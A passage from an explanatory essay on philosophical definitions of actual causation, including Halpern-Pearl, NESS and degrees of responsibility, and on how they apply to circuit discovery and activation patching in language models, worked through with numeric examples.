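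In preemption, only one of the candidate causes produces the effect. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) gives the example of a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee fires and the victim dies. The victim would have died anyway, so the trainee's shot fails the but-for test, although it clearly killed the victim.

Lewis could handle the assassins. His theory, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as one of chains of counterfactual dependence, requires only that but-for steps lead from cause to effect. Once the trainee's bullet is in the air, the supervisor has already held back, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the trainee's shot. (Chains bring their own trouble, since they make causation transitive.)

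The chain of dependence breaks when the backup could still produce the effect right up until the effect occurs. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If her rock had vanished at any point on its way, Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, so the shattering doesn't depend on any intermediate step.

### Causal models, contexts and interventions

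Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl designed their definition to handle such cases. It applies to a structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations. Exogenous variables have values set outside the model, and each endogenous variable has an equation that computes its value from other variables.

A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable. As long as no variable affects itself through a loop, the context determines the values of all the other variables. To find those values, one solves the equations in order, starting with those for the variables that depend only on the context.

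An intervention, written X ← x, replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves all other equations unchanged. The equations work in one direction, like assignments in a program. If Y = X + 1, setting X to 5 makes Y equal 6, but setting Y to 6 does not change X.

A forward pass fits this scheme well. The prompt is the context, the components' outputs are endogenous variables, and the weights define the equations. Activation patching is an intervention. Researchers know these equations exactly, unlike those in the forest and bottle examples.

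Only endogenous variables can be causes. If oxygen is part of the context in a model of a forest fire, it cannot be a cause of the fire in that model. Likewise, if the whole prompt is the context, no word in it can be a cause of the answer. A researcher who wants to test whether the second "John" made GPT-2 small write "Mary" has to make the prompt's tokens endogenous.

### The modified definition

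Halpern and Pearl published their definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. Let M be a causal model, u a context, X one or more endogenous variables with actual values x, and φ the effect. The symbol ⊨ means that what follows is true in that model and context, and ¬φ means that φ does not happen. X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

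AC1. (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.

AC2 holds if φ would be false when X is set to some alternative values x′ and some set W of other endogenous variables is held at its actual values w. Formally, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.

AC3. No smaller subset of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the cause and the effect both happened. AC2 is the but-for test, except that one may hold any other variables at their actual values while changing X. AC3 requires that the cause include nothing unnecessary. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

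W is the contingency, which *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) calls the "contingency set". W can be empty, and AC2 is then the but-for test. Any single variable that is a but-for cause is therefore an actual cause. When X contains several variables, each is "part of a cause". Finding a suitable W can be slow, because the problem is NP-complete even for a single suspected cause.

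The 2001 and 2005 versions allow more contingencies, because they let one set the variables in W to values they never had. For example, one can suppose that Billy did not throw. Without restrictions, this would make almost anything a cause, so both versions require that the effect still occur under the contingency when X has its actual value, even if one resets any of the variables outside W to their actual values. The 2005 version also requires the effect to occur when one makes only some of the changes to W.

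An example from Mark Hopkins and Pearl prompted that extra requirement. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires a second gun. In fact A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. The 2001 version counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had shot and C had not. The 2005 version rejects this contingency because, with only C's shot removed, B still does not shoot and the prisoner lives. The modified definition rules the contingency out from the start, because B did not shoot and the definition does not allow supposing otherwise.

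The modified definition is the strictest. Halpern proved that any part of a cause under this definition is a cause under both older versions, but the reverse does not hold.

### Two fires at once

Let L be 1 if lightning strikes, MD be 1 if the arsonist drops a match, and FF be 1 if the forest burns. Either is enough, so

FF = max(L, MD).

When the lightning and the match both occur, all three variables are 1. To test whether the lightning is a cause, we set L to 0. MD is the only variable besides the fire itself that we could hold fixed, and its actual value is 1, so FF stays at 1 whether or not we hold it. The lightning therefore fails AC2, and the match fails for the same reason.

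Setting both to 0 makes FF 0, so the pair satisfies AC2. It also satisfies AC3, because neither satisfies AC2 alone. Under the modified definition, lightning and match together are the cause of the fire, and each is part of that cause.

The older versions allow the contingency MD = 0, in which there is no match and the forest burns if and only if lightning strikes. The safeguard also holds, because when L = 1 the forest burns whether MD is 0 or 1. The lightning is therefore a cause by itself, and so is the match.

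Suppose instead that the fire needs both, so that FF = min(L, MD). Each is then a but-for cause, and all three versions count it as a cause. The older versions therefore classify each event the same way whether the fire needed both or only one, while the modified definition distinguishes the two cases. However, as Halpern notes, what people ordinarily call causes are often only parts of causes under the modified definition.

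### Suzy's rock and Billy's rock

With only three variables (Suzy throws, Billy throws, the bottle shatters), the rocks have the same equation as the fires, and no definition could tell Suzy from Billy. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a variable for each rock's hit. ST and BT are 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH are 1 if their rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS is 1 if it shatters:

SH = ST

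BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, otherwise 0

BS = max(SH, BH).

The second equation encodes the fact that Suzy's rock arrives first. The table shows what happened and what follows from three interventions.

| Intervention | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
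| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If Suzy does not throw, Billy's rock hits and the bottle still shatters, so her throw is not a but-for cause. But Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, so BH = 0. If we hold BH at 0 and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not shatter. AC2 therefore holds with W = {BH}, and Suzy's throw is a cause.

The same move does not work for Billy. His throw would matter only if SH were held at 0, but its actual value is 1, and at that value the bottle shatters whatever Billy does. His throw is not part of a larger cause either. Any set of variables whose change keeps the bottle whole must include Suzy's throw or her hit. Changing either one is enough when BH is held at 0, so AC3 rules out any set that also includes Billy's throw.

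The third row of the table is odd because Billy throws perfectly at an intact bottle, with nothing in the way, and still misses. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, admit that holding variables fixed can look ad hoc, but defend it as a way to examine one causal path at a time. For example, an applicant's gender might affect a loan decision through salary and through the lender's prejudice about who repays. To isolate the effect through salary, we change the applicant's gender while holding the lender's perception of the applicant's reliability at its actual value.

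*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives a better loan example. A bank checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. If Alice were a man, the bank would have checked her credit score and rejected her. If she had good credit, the bank would still have rejected her without checking it. Changing either one alone doesn't get her the loan, so neither gender nor credit is a but-for cause. But Alice did not in fact fail a credit check. If we hold that fixed, changing her gender gets her the loan and changing her credit score does not, so her gender is the cause.

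In a network, the corresponding experiment corrupts one component while freezing another at its value from the original run. Ordinary patching lets the second component change in response, as Billy's rock does in the second row of the table.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, repaired the but-for test differently. His NESS test counts a condition as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. This means that all the conditions in the set occurred and were together enough for the effect, but would not have been enough without this one. The lightning alone forms a sufficient set, and removing it leaves an empty set, which is not sufficient. The same is true of the other fire, so the test counts both as causes, as most people would.

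Halpern's main objection in 2008 was that nobody had defined "sufficient" precisely. Suppose Paula poisons Victoria's tea and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison acts. The poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for death, so Paula's poison passes the test even though the bullet killed Victoria. Wright, who devised the example, observed in 1985 that the poison would be a cause only if Victoria was still alive when it took effect. Halpern objected that this condition adds nothing to sufficiency, because Victoria dies either way.

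Beckers answered the complaint by applying the test one equation at a time. A direct cause of a variable's value is a necessary element of a set that is sufficient according to that variable's own equation. An indirect cause is connected to the effect by a chain of direct causes. Suzy's throw was sufficient for her hit, and her hit was sufficient for the shattering. Billy's chain fails at the first step because his rock never hit.

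The chained test still counts too many things as causes. If Suzy had not thrown, her rock would not have hit, so Billy's would have, and the bottle would have shattered. Each step is a direct cause of the next, so the test would count Suzy's *not* throwing as a cause of the shattering. For a value to be a cause, Beckers's Counterfactual NESS definition also requires that some alternative value would not have produced the same effect by the same route or by part of it.

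When Suzy throws, the bottle breaks by a route through SH alone. If she had not thrown, the route would have run through both SH and BH, which is longer, so her throw is a cause. When she does not throw, the actual route is the one through SH and BH. Throwing would have broken the bottle through SH alone, which is part of that route, so her not throwing is not a cause.

NESS and counterfactual definitions may differ less than authors have often suggested by presenting them as opposites. Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have proposed seven definitions since 2020 and argued that regularity and "factual" accounts do better than counterfactual ones. Beckers proved in 2026 that Andreas and Günther's latest definition is equivalent to one of their regularity definitions and also to a counterfactual one. Equivalent definitions agree in every possible model, so no example can favour one over another.

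### Production, dependence and influence

Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, argues that "cause" covers two basically different relations, dependence and production. Dependence is the but-for relation, in which e would not have occurred without c. Production is harder to define, but in it c helps to bring about e. Suzy's throw produces the shattering, though the shattering does not depend on it. When a doctor forgets to treat a patient who then stays ill, the illness depends on the omission, but an omission does not seem to produce anything.

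Process theories of causation start from something close to production. *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (Fatemi and Gowda, 2024) describes Wesley Salmon's version, in which continuous processes in space and time transmit causal influence from cause to effect. Patching measures dependence, even though the arrows from input to output in a circuit diagram suggest production. Some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku affect an answer by staying inactive, which makes them more like the doctor's omission than a thrown rock.

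Lewis eventually gave up the 1973 theory for another. In "Causation as Influence" (2000), causation depends on whether altering the cause in various ways would have altered whether, when or how the effect happened, not just on whether the effect would have happened without the cause. If Suzy had thrown a little later or picked a heavier rock, the bottle would have shattered a little later or differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. A weakness of this theory is that nearly everything influences nearly everything else slightly, so someone has to decide how much influence is enough.

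The concept of influence suits a network's continuous outputs. A head that lowers the margin from 3 to 2 influences the margin, even though the model would write "Mary" with or without it. Whether that head counts as a cause depends partly on whether we are explaining the margin or the word.

*Metaphysics of Causation* (Kistler, 2025) surveys six families of theories, including counterfactual and process theories, and concludes that none fully reduces causation to something else, though some help distinguish different concepts of cause. *Counterfactual Spaces* cites some authors who have stopped looking for a single definition and argue for several. Halpern also claims little for the modified definition, writing in 2015 that one can at best show that a definition is useful.

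### Degrees of responsibility

Under the Halpern-Pearl definitions a variable either is a cause or is not, which hides differences that people care about. If a candidate wins 11–0, each voter is a cause of the victory under the older versions, just as in a 6–5 win. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a scale, based on the 2001 version:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1).

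A cause's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change from their actual values before the effect depends on that cause. In a 6–5 win, every winning vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each winning voter's responsibility is 1. In an 11–0 win, five other voters must switch sides before a vote becomes decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. Each of the two fires has responsibility 1/2. Anything that is not a cause has responsibility 0.

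Chockler and Halpern also give Suzy a responsibility of 1/2, because her throw matters only if we take away Billy's. This assumes that we may not hold BH at 0. If we may, no other variable has to change from its actual value, so k is 0 and Suzy's responsibility is 1. Her responsibility therefore depends on whether the odd world in the table counts as a fair comparison.

People's judgments seem to follow this kind of pattern. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment with a group triangle-counting game, in which this measure was better than a simple counterfactual model at predicting how participants assigned responsibility.

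Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent could have expected to have, given what the agent knew. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, the marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have blame 1/10. Neither measure captures moral responsibility, since both leave out intentions and the other actions an agent could have taken.

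### The verdict depends on the variables

Adding two variables separated Suzy from Billy, but critics of the definition reply that a modeller who can add variables can get almost any answer. For example, Halpern's own variant of the forest fire adds a variable B that is 1 if there is a match but no lightning, and the forest burns if L or B is 1. For every combination of lightning and match, the outcome is the same as before. When both occur, B is 0. If we hold B at 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire. The lightning is now a cause by itself, and the match is not part of any cause.

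Halpern considers this a strength. Someone who includes B presumably cares whether the fire came about through lightning, and the match made no difference to that. The defence is reasonable, but it makes "the match was not a cause" partly a statement about the modeller's interests.

In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) uses the example of a lamp to defend adding variables to a causal model. The lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and it lights if at least two switches match. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are at −1. Intuitively, A did nothing, but the 2005 definition counts it as a cause because A would have mattered if B had been at 1. Halpern points out that the same equation also describes a lamp that lights if some position is unused. In that lamp, A did contribute, because it was not at 0 and so left that position unused.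 The two lamps behave identically and differ only in mechanism, so the model needs variables for the mechanism to distinguish them. Even without these variables, the modified definition does not count A as a cause in the first lamp, but it needs them to count A as a cause in the second.

Changing how variables encode the facts can also change the verdict. Suppose that B copies A and E copies D, with no connection between the pairs. The same facts can be described without A, using a variable X that is 1 if A and D agree. B is then computed from X and D, so D becomes a cause of B. The philosopher Ned Hall called this result "plainly silly". Halpern agrees if the world really consists of two separate pairs. But suppose that B and E are a pollster's records of two people's political preferences, and the pollster learns the second person's preference directly but learns only that the first person's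 matches it. Then D, the second person's preference, really is a cause of B. The right variables match how the process works.

Interpretability researchers face this choice whenever they describe activations as features instead of neurons. They have the advantage that a network's intermediate values exist and researchers can change them, whereas the lamp's modellers may invent mechanism variables with no physical counterpart. But there are many mathematically possible ways to divide up those values, and the weights do not determine which is correct.

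In *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that added variables change the verdict only if they create a new path, not if they lie along an existing one. SH and BH created a new path, from Suzy's throw through her hit to Billy's miss. Halpern later proved that, without further restrictions, adding variables can switch a verdict between "cause" and "not a cause" indefinitely, even if each addition preserves all the earlier relations.

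Whether something counts as a cause also depends on which alternative values are possible. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) describes a case in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given nothing, her dose is a but-for cause and Jane's is not a cause under the modified definition. If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, neither woman could have saved Bob alone, and Jane's dose becomes part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn asks why Jane's status should depend on what Julie might have done instead. The same question arises in patching, where the corrupted prompt supplies the alternative values.

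### What counts as normal

Some pairs of cases have identical equations but call for different verdicts about causation. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote. This equation has the same form as the one for a forest that burns if there is lightning or a match. Most people call the lightning a cause of the fire, but few would say that the antidote caused the survival, so no definition based only on the equations can match both judgments.

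Halpern solved this in 2008 by adding a ranking of possible situations from normal to far-fetched. A contingency can reveal a cause only if the resulting situation is at least as normal as what actually happened. People rarely poison coffee, so we can't count the antidote as a cause by imagining that the coffee was poisoned. The modified definition solves only part of the problem without a ranking. The antidote is no longer a cause by itself, but it still forms one together with the assassin's restraint. Adding the ranking rules out this joint cause too.

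Normality also helps with omissions. Suppose a hospital has a hundred doctors, and the one assigned to a patient forgets to treat them. The other ninety-nine did not treat the patient either, but only the assigned doctor normally would have, so only that doctor's omission is a cause. Normality also limits the switching between verdicts. Under suitable assumptions, adding variables can turn a cause into a non-cause, but adding more cannot turn it back.

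The modeller also chooses the normality ranking, and this choice can change the verdict in the rock example. Under the modified definition, Suzy's throw counts as a cause only because of the situation in which Billy's perfect throw misses for no reason. If the modeller ranks that situation as less normal than what happened, the definition no longer gives the intended verdict that Suzy's throw was a cause.

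For networks, normality is a reason to use replacement values from real prompts rather than zeros, which a head may never output in ordinary use. The difficulty with Billy's rock remains, because patching one component while freezing another can create a combination of activations that no prompt would produce, even if each value came from a real run.

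## Does a faithful circuit contain the actual causes of the output?

Suppose GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary", and a query circuit reproduces this answer. We can check whether the circuit contains the actual causes of "Mary" by writing the forward pass as a causal model and applying Halpern's definition to it.

### The forward pass as a causal model

As noted earlier, the prompt is the context and the components' outputs are the variables. Each head and MLP layer has one output per token. The example sentence has 13 tokens and the model has 156 heads and MLP layers, which makes 2,028 variables. Each has an equation of the form

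hᵢ = fᵢ(prompt, outputs of earlier components),

where the weights determine fᵢ. If the circuit consists of edges, as in Wu and Barez's method, each edge needs a variable too, which simply copies the output that the edge carries. Patching an edge means changing its copy and leaving the other copies alone.

The last variable is the margin m, and the effect is an event defined on it:

φ: m > 0.

With "John" as the alternative token, φ is true if "Mary" scores higher than "John".

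In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) treat neural networks as causal models of this kind. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts the modified definition for network predictions, partly because that definition avoids known problems with preemption and takes less computation than the older versions. AC1 is always true here, since the output occurred and the components actually had the values in question, so whether those values count as an actual cause of the output depends on AC2 and AC3.

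### What faithfulness tests and what AC2 tests

Let C be the circuit and R the rest of the network. The faithfulness test runs the original prompt with R corrupted and checks whether the output remains:

[R ← corrupted] φ.

(Strictly, Wu and Barez check how close the margin stays to its original value, not whether it stays above zero.) AC2 takes a suspected cause X and checks whether the output disappears when X is corrupted and some set W of other variables keeps its actual values:

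[X ← corrupted, W ← actual] ¬φ.

Faithfulness is therefore a test of sufficiency, and Geiger and colleagues describe circuit analysis in the same terms. AC2 is a weak test of necessity, because X has to be necessary only while the variables in W are held fixed.

The faithfulness test also gives R values that it did not have in the original run, which the 2001 version of the definition allows but the modified version does not. As a safeguard, the 2001 version requires that the effect still occur under the contingency when the suspected cause has its actual value. This requirement is very close to a faithfulness test, so a faithful circuit has a better claim to be a cause under the 2001 version than under the modified one.

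Interpretability researchers can already freeze components using a method called path patching. In Geiger and colleagues' formalization, the researcher chooses a sender, one or more receivers and a set of components to freeze. The researcher runs the model with the sender's value taken from another prompt and the frozen components held at their original values, and records what the receivers compute. In a second run, the researcher sets the receivers to these recorded values and lets the model recompute everything after them.

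The frozen components play the role of W. If the output disappears, the sender satisfies AC2, provided that the causal model has a variable for each edge. If the output remains, the sender may still be a cause, because AC2 requires only that some choice of frozen variables makes the output disappear, and path patching freezes only the set that isolates the route under study.

### An example with three components

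Suppose that three components, a, b and c, add 3, 2 and 1 to a score, and that each adds 0 when corrupted. They feed the score directly and do not affect one another. The output occurs if the score is above 2.5, so

margin = a + b + c − 2.5.

In the original run, the score is 6 and the margin is 3.5. The table shows every way of corrupting some of the components.

| Left clean | Corrupted | Score | Does the output occur? | NDF of the clean components |
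|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | none | 6 | Yes | 1 |
| a, b | c | 5 | Yes | 0.83 |
| a, c | b | 4 | Yes | 0.67 |
| b, c | a | 3 | Yes | 0.50 |
| a | b, c | 3 | Yes | 0.50 |
| b | a, c | 2 | No | 0.33 |
| c | a, b | 1 | No | 0.17 |
| none | a, b, c | 0 | No | 0 |

The minimal sufficient sets are {a} and {b, c}. Each preserves the output when everything else is corrupted, but not if any of its own members is corrupted too. The minimal flipping sets are {a, b} and {a, c}. Corrupting both members of either set removes the output, but corrupting only one does not.

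The smallest faithful circuit is {a}. But if we remove a from the full network, the score is still 3, so disabling a would not prevent the output. Freezing b and c makes no difference, because removing a doesn't change their values. Under the modified definition, the causes are {a, b} and {a, c}, so a is only part of a cause, and reporting it as the cause would leave out b and c.

The NDF of {a} is

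1 − |3.5 − 0.5| / |3.5 − (−2.5)| = 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

The circuit {b, c} has the same NDF, although it shares no components with {a}. An NDF of 0.5 is enough to produce the output here, but if the output required a score above 5.5, the circuit {a, b} would fail to produce it despite an NDF of 0.83. Changing the threshold does not change any circuit's NDF, because the formula uses only differences between margins.

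Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1/2 for all three components. None of them is decisive in the original run, but each becomes decisive after one other component changes. The output depends on a when b is corrupted, and on both b and c when a is corrupted. Component a adds three times as much as c, but they have the same degree of responsibility because it depends only on how many other components have to change.

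AC3 requires a cause to be minimal, and an edge budget does not ensure this. A method that keeps the 5,000 highest-scoring edges returns 5,000 even if 50 would be enough. Searching for a smaller circuit does not ensure it either, because the search looks for a small set that preserves the output when kept, while AC3 requires a minimal set that flips the output when removed. With a budget of two, the method would return {a, b}, which is larger than it needs to be to produce the output but is exactly one of the causes. Dropping b leaves a smaller circuit that still produces the output, but removing that circuit no longer prevents the output.

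### How the analyst's choices change the verdict

In an example from Halpern, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. Which company counts as a cause depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish. If it takes 120 kilograms, each company is a cause. If it takes 80, only A is a cause under the modified definition, and if it takes 50, the two companies are a cause only together.

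In a network, the threshold can depend on which alternative token is chosen. Suppose the score in the example is the logit of "Mary", and "John" has a logit of 2.5 regardless of a, b and c. The causes are then the two pairs already given. If "Mary" is instead compared with a name whose logit is 3.5, corrupting a alone puts "Mary" below that name, so a is a but-for cause by itself. The other cause is {b, c}.

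"Mary outscores John" is also a different event from "the model writes Mary", since a third word can outscore both. Sometimes even corrupting the whole network does not change the answer. In the first marketing question discussed earlier, for example, the model favoured the right option even on the corrupted prompt. An analyst looking for causes would then do better to choose another corrupted prompt or a different event, such as "the margin is above 90 percent of its original value".

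What counts as a cause also depends on the size of the units. If an analyst treats b and c as one component, the combined component adds 3 and is sufficient by itself. The network then has the same structure as the forest with two fires, and the only cause is a and the combined component together. If the analyst instead splits a into two neurons that add 2 and 1, no single unit is sufficient. Geiger and colleagues treat any proposed division of the network as a hypothesis to test by experiment.

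Finally, suppose the corrupted prompt removes only some of the decisive information, so that a still adds 1 when corrupted. Corrupting a and c now leaves a score of 3, which is enough to keep the output. The only cause is {a, b}, which excludes c. But b is now sufficient by itself, because the corrupted a supplies the missing point.

Experiments suggest that replacement values matter this much in practice. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, extracted circuits from small image classifiers by replacing the other components' activations with zeros or averages, then checked whether each circuit stayed faithful for every replacement value in a continuous range. Only 33 to 63 percent did, depending on the dataset and method. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were much easier to get with activation patching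 than with averages, but that averages led to much more complete circuits. Joshi and colleagues conclude that ablating a circuit establishes an effect "for the chosen ablation, not yet a unique localisation".

### How sufficient sets and flipping sets are related

In the example, each minimal flipping set shares at least one component with every minimal sufficient set. A set that overlaps every set in a family is called a hitting set of that family. The minimal flipping sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets, and the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the flipping sets.

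For the proof, first suppose that a set F misses some sufficient set S. Corrupting F leaves all of S clean, so the output stays the same and F is not a flipping set. Every flipping set must therefore hit every sufficient set. Conversely, suppose that F hits every sufficient set. If corrupting F left the output unchanged, the components still clean would form a sufficient set that F misses, a contradiction. So F is a flipping set.

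The first half of the proof assumes that making more components clean never undoes the output, a property Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. They prove the relation for the smallest sets of each kind, and the argument above extends it to all minimal sets.

If monotonicity holds, a circuit that preserves the output must contain at least one member of every flipping set. It must therefore contain every but-for cause, because a but-for cause is a flipping set with one member. If the circuit is also minimal, each of its components belongs to some minimal flipping set, because corrupting that component along with everything outside the circuit makes the output disappear. When the components do not affect one another, as in the example, the minimal flipping sets are the actual causes. Every component of a minimal faithful circuit is then part of a cause, though the circuit may leave out other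 parts, as {a} leaves out b and c.

When components affect one another, freezing can reveal causes that are not in any minimal flipping set. This can happen when a backup head takes over from the one removed.

### Components that work against the output

Real networks often violate monotonicity, because some components lower the score of the answer the model gives. Add a fourth component d to the example, which subtracts 2 when clean and nothing when corrupted. The original score is now

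3 + 2 + 1 − 2 = 4,

and the output still occurs. If we corrupt b, the score falls to 2 and the output disappears, so b is a but-for cause. So is a, since corrupting it leaves a score of 1. Corrupting c leaves a score of 3, and c is not part of any cause.

But the circuit {a, c} also has a score of 4, the same as the full network, and therefore an NDF of 1. It is perfectly faithful, yet it omits a but-for cause and includes a component that is not part of any cause. Its score matches the full network's because the omitted components, b and d, cancel out.

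The marketing question shows that monotonicity can fail in a real model. The margin was lower with 5,000 edges clean than with every edge corrupted, so restoring those edges made the answer less likely. High faithfulness therefore does not guarantee that a circuit contains even the but-for causes. The only way to know is to remove components from the full network and check whether the output changes.

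### What happens when researchers remove a circuit

Wu and Barez tested their query circuits by corrupting every edge in the circuit, keeping the rest of the network clean, and computing the NDF of what was left. The scores were uniformly low, and on multiple-choice questions they were no better than for random sets of edges. In the three-component example, the remainder {b, c} has an NDF of 0.5 after we remove {a}, so the low scores suggest that there isn't typically a second, equally good circuit outside the first.

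Wu and Barez take this as evidence that their circuits are necessary. It does suggest that removing the circuits usually changes the margin a lot, but a low NDF does not show which way the margin moved or whether the answer changed. The scores were also low for methods whose circuits were unfaithful, so removing a set of edges can disrupt the answer even if that set could not have produced it.

Wu and Barez ran a more direct test on gender bias in GPT-2 small. For prompts such as "The doctor said that", they measured the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she". Out of 986 prompts, 50 had a difference of more than 0.5 in favour of the stereotype. They extracted ten circuits for each of these 50 and kept the 32 prompts whose best circuit had an NDF above 0.8. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as more readable features, to find gender-related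 features in the best and worst circuits for each prompt. They set those features to zero and measured the bias again.

The average bias was initially 0.542. Removing the gender features found in the best circuits lowered it by 0.063, compared with 0.011 for those found in the worst circuits. The reduction per feature was also larger for the best circuits, at 0.006 against 0.001, so the number of features alone does not explain the difference.

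This supports Wu and Barez's claim that circuits with a higher NDF are more useful for changing the model's behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that the gender features were necessary for the model's pronoun preference. Removing them reduced the bias, but about 88 percent of it remained even with the best circuits. The reductions also varied little between prompts, so the model almost certainly still preferred the same pronoun on every prompt.

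The result also doesn't show that the circuits were unnecessary. Wu and Barez removed only the gender-related features and left the rest of each circuit working. The remaining bias could have come from features whose labels don't mention gender, such as those for doctors, or from components outside the circuit. One could determine whether a circuit was a flipping set by corrupting all of it on its prompt and checking whether the preferred pronoun changed.

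Studies of task circuits more often remove the whole circuit, and some find it both sufficient and necessary. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, removing the circuit reduced accuracy to 0 percent in 69 of 75 cases. Others find a small set of components that is necessary but far from sufficient. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that corrupting only the 20 highest-scoring edges reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in all four models tested, but reproducing the behaviour often required a large circuit.

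*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) describes a more extreme case in models that process images and text. Ablating a small set of heads removed at least 90 percent of the models' ability to tell directions apart, as measured by the margin, but no circuit recovered any of that ability until it included nearly all the heads. The three-component example behaves the same way if the output requires a score above 5.5, because then every component is a but-for cause and only all three together are sufficient.

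The circuit that best reproduces a behaviour may also differ from the one whose removal best disables it. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods that learn which heads to include. Matryoshka Attribution corrupts everything outside the circuit during training, while the paper's own method, JuntaLearner, corrupts the circuit itself. Matryoshka Attribution found the more faithful circuit in eight of fifteen combinations of model and task, but removing JuntaLearner's circuit did more damage to the behaviour in twelve. Each method did better on the test that resembled its training, though Matryoshka Attribution's lead in faithfulness was narrow.

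A large effect from removing a circuit can also be misleading. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the damage from removing other tasks' circuits. For circuits of heads and MLP layers found with EAP-IG, accuracy differed by only 0.7 percentage points. These circuits shared many MLP layers that the model seems to need for almost everything.

When a layer does the same work on the original and corrupted prompts, whether it counts as a cause depends on the values used to replace its output. Setting the output to zero removes everything the layer does, so the layer can count as a cause. Patching in its output from the corrupted prompt makes no difference, so the layer is treated as part of the background, like the oxygen in a forest fire.

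### Do attribution graphs show production?

Attribution graphs do not fit neatly into this comparison, because researchers build them without corrupting anything. In the three-component example, the graph would show contributions of 3, 2 and 1 whether the output required a score above 2.5, in which case no component is a but-for cause, or above 5.5, in which case all three are.

One can argue by analogy that these graphs track what Hall called production, while query circuits and AC2 track dependence, though this is not an established result. A feature that helped produce the output appears in the graph even if something else would have made up for its absence, and a feature that stayed at zero does not appear even if it would have taken over. This matches most people's judgments about Suzy and Billy, and it doesn't require imagining a strange situation in which a perfect throw misses.

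But production is supposed to be about what actually happened, and the contributions depend partly on how researchers describe the run. They come from a replacement model with frozen attention, which may not work the way the original does. The number 3 for component a is also relative to a baseline of zero. If the component normally adds 2, only 1 of those 3 points is specific to this prompt, and working that out requires a comparison with other prompts.

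The graph can also include components that made the output less likely. In the version with d, the graph would show an edge of −2 into the score, and pruning by absolute influence could keep d and drop c. It would be odd to say that d helped produce an output that occurred despite it. An attribution graph is therefore better evidence of which features took part in the computation than of which ones the output depended on.

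## What if several components were each enough to produce the output?

Circuit searches usually change one component at a time, or estimate the effect of doing so. In the earlier example, where a, b and c add 3, 2 and 1 to a score that must exceed 2.5, this method finds no causes, because the score stays above 2.5 when any single component is removed. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this problem is systematic in interpretability research, because researchers test for but-for causes in networks where many components do similar work.

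### How single ablations miss redundant causes

Mueller's example has two neurons that feed a third, whose response levels off. Suppose that each of the two adds 6 to the third neuron's input x, and that the third neuron's activation is

1 / (1 + e^(3 − x)).

When neither neuron is active, x is 0 and the third neuron's activation is about 0.05. When one is active, x is 6 and the activation is 0.95. When both are active, x is 12 and the activation is almost 1. Ablating either neuron alone therefore lowers the activation by only 0.05, while ablating both lowers it by 0.95. A search that ignores effects below 0.1 would drop both neurons, although the third neuron fired only because of them.

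Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the two neurons together are the cause, like the lightning and the match, but an analyst has to ablate both at once to discover this. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, and far more groups of three or more.

Mueller expects such cases to be common because some of the many neurons in a layer probably have similar effects. Researchers can also prune networks, or train smaller ones to imitate them, with little loss in performance. Mueller infers that ablation methods probably miss more causes than researchers assume, though it is unclear how many or of what kind.

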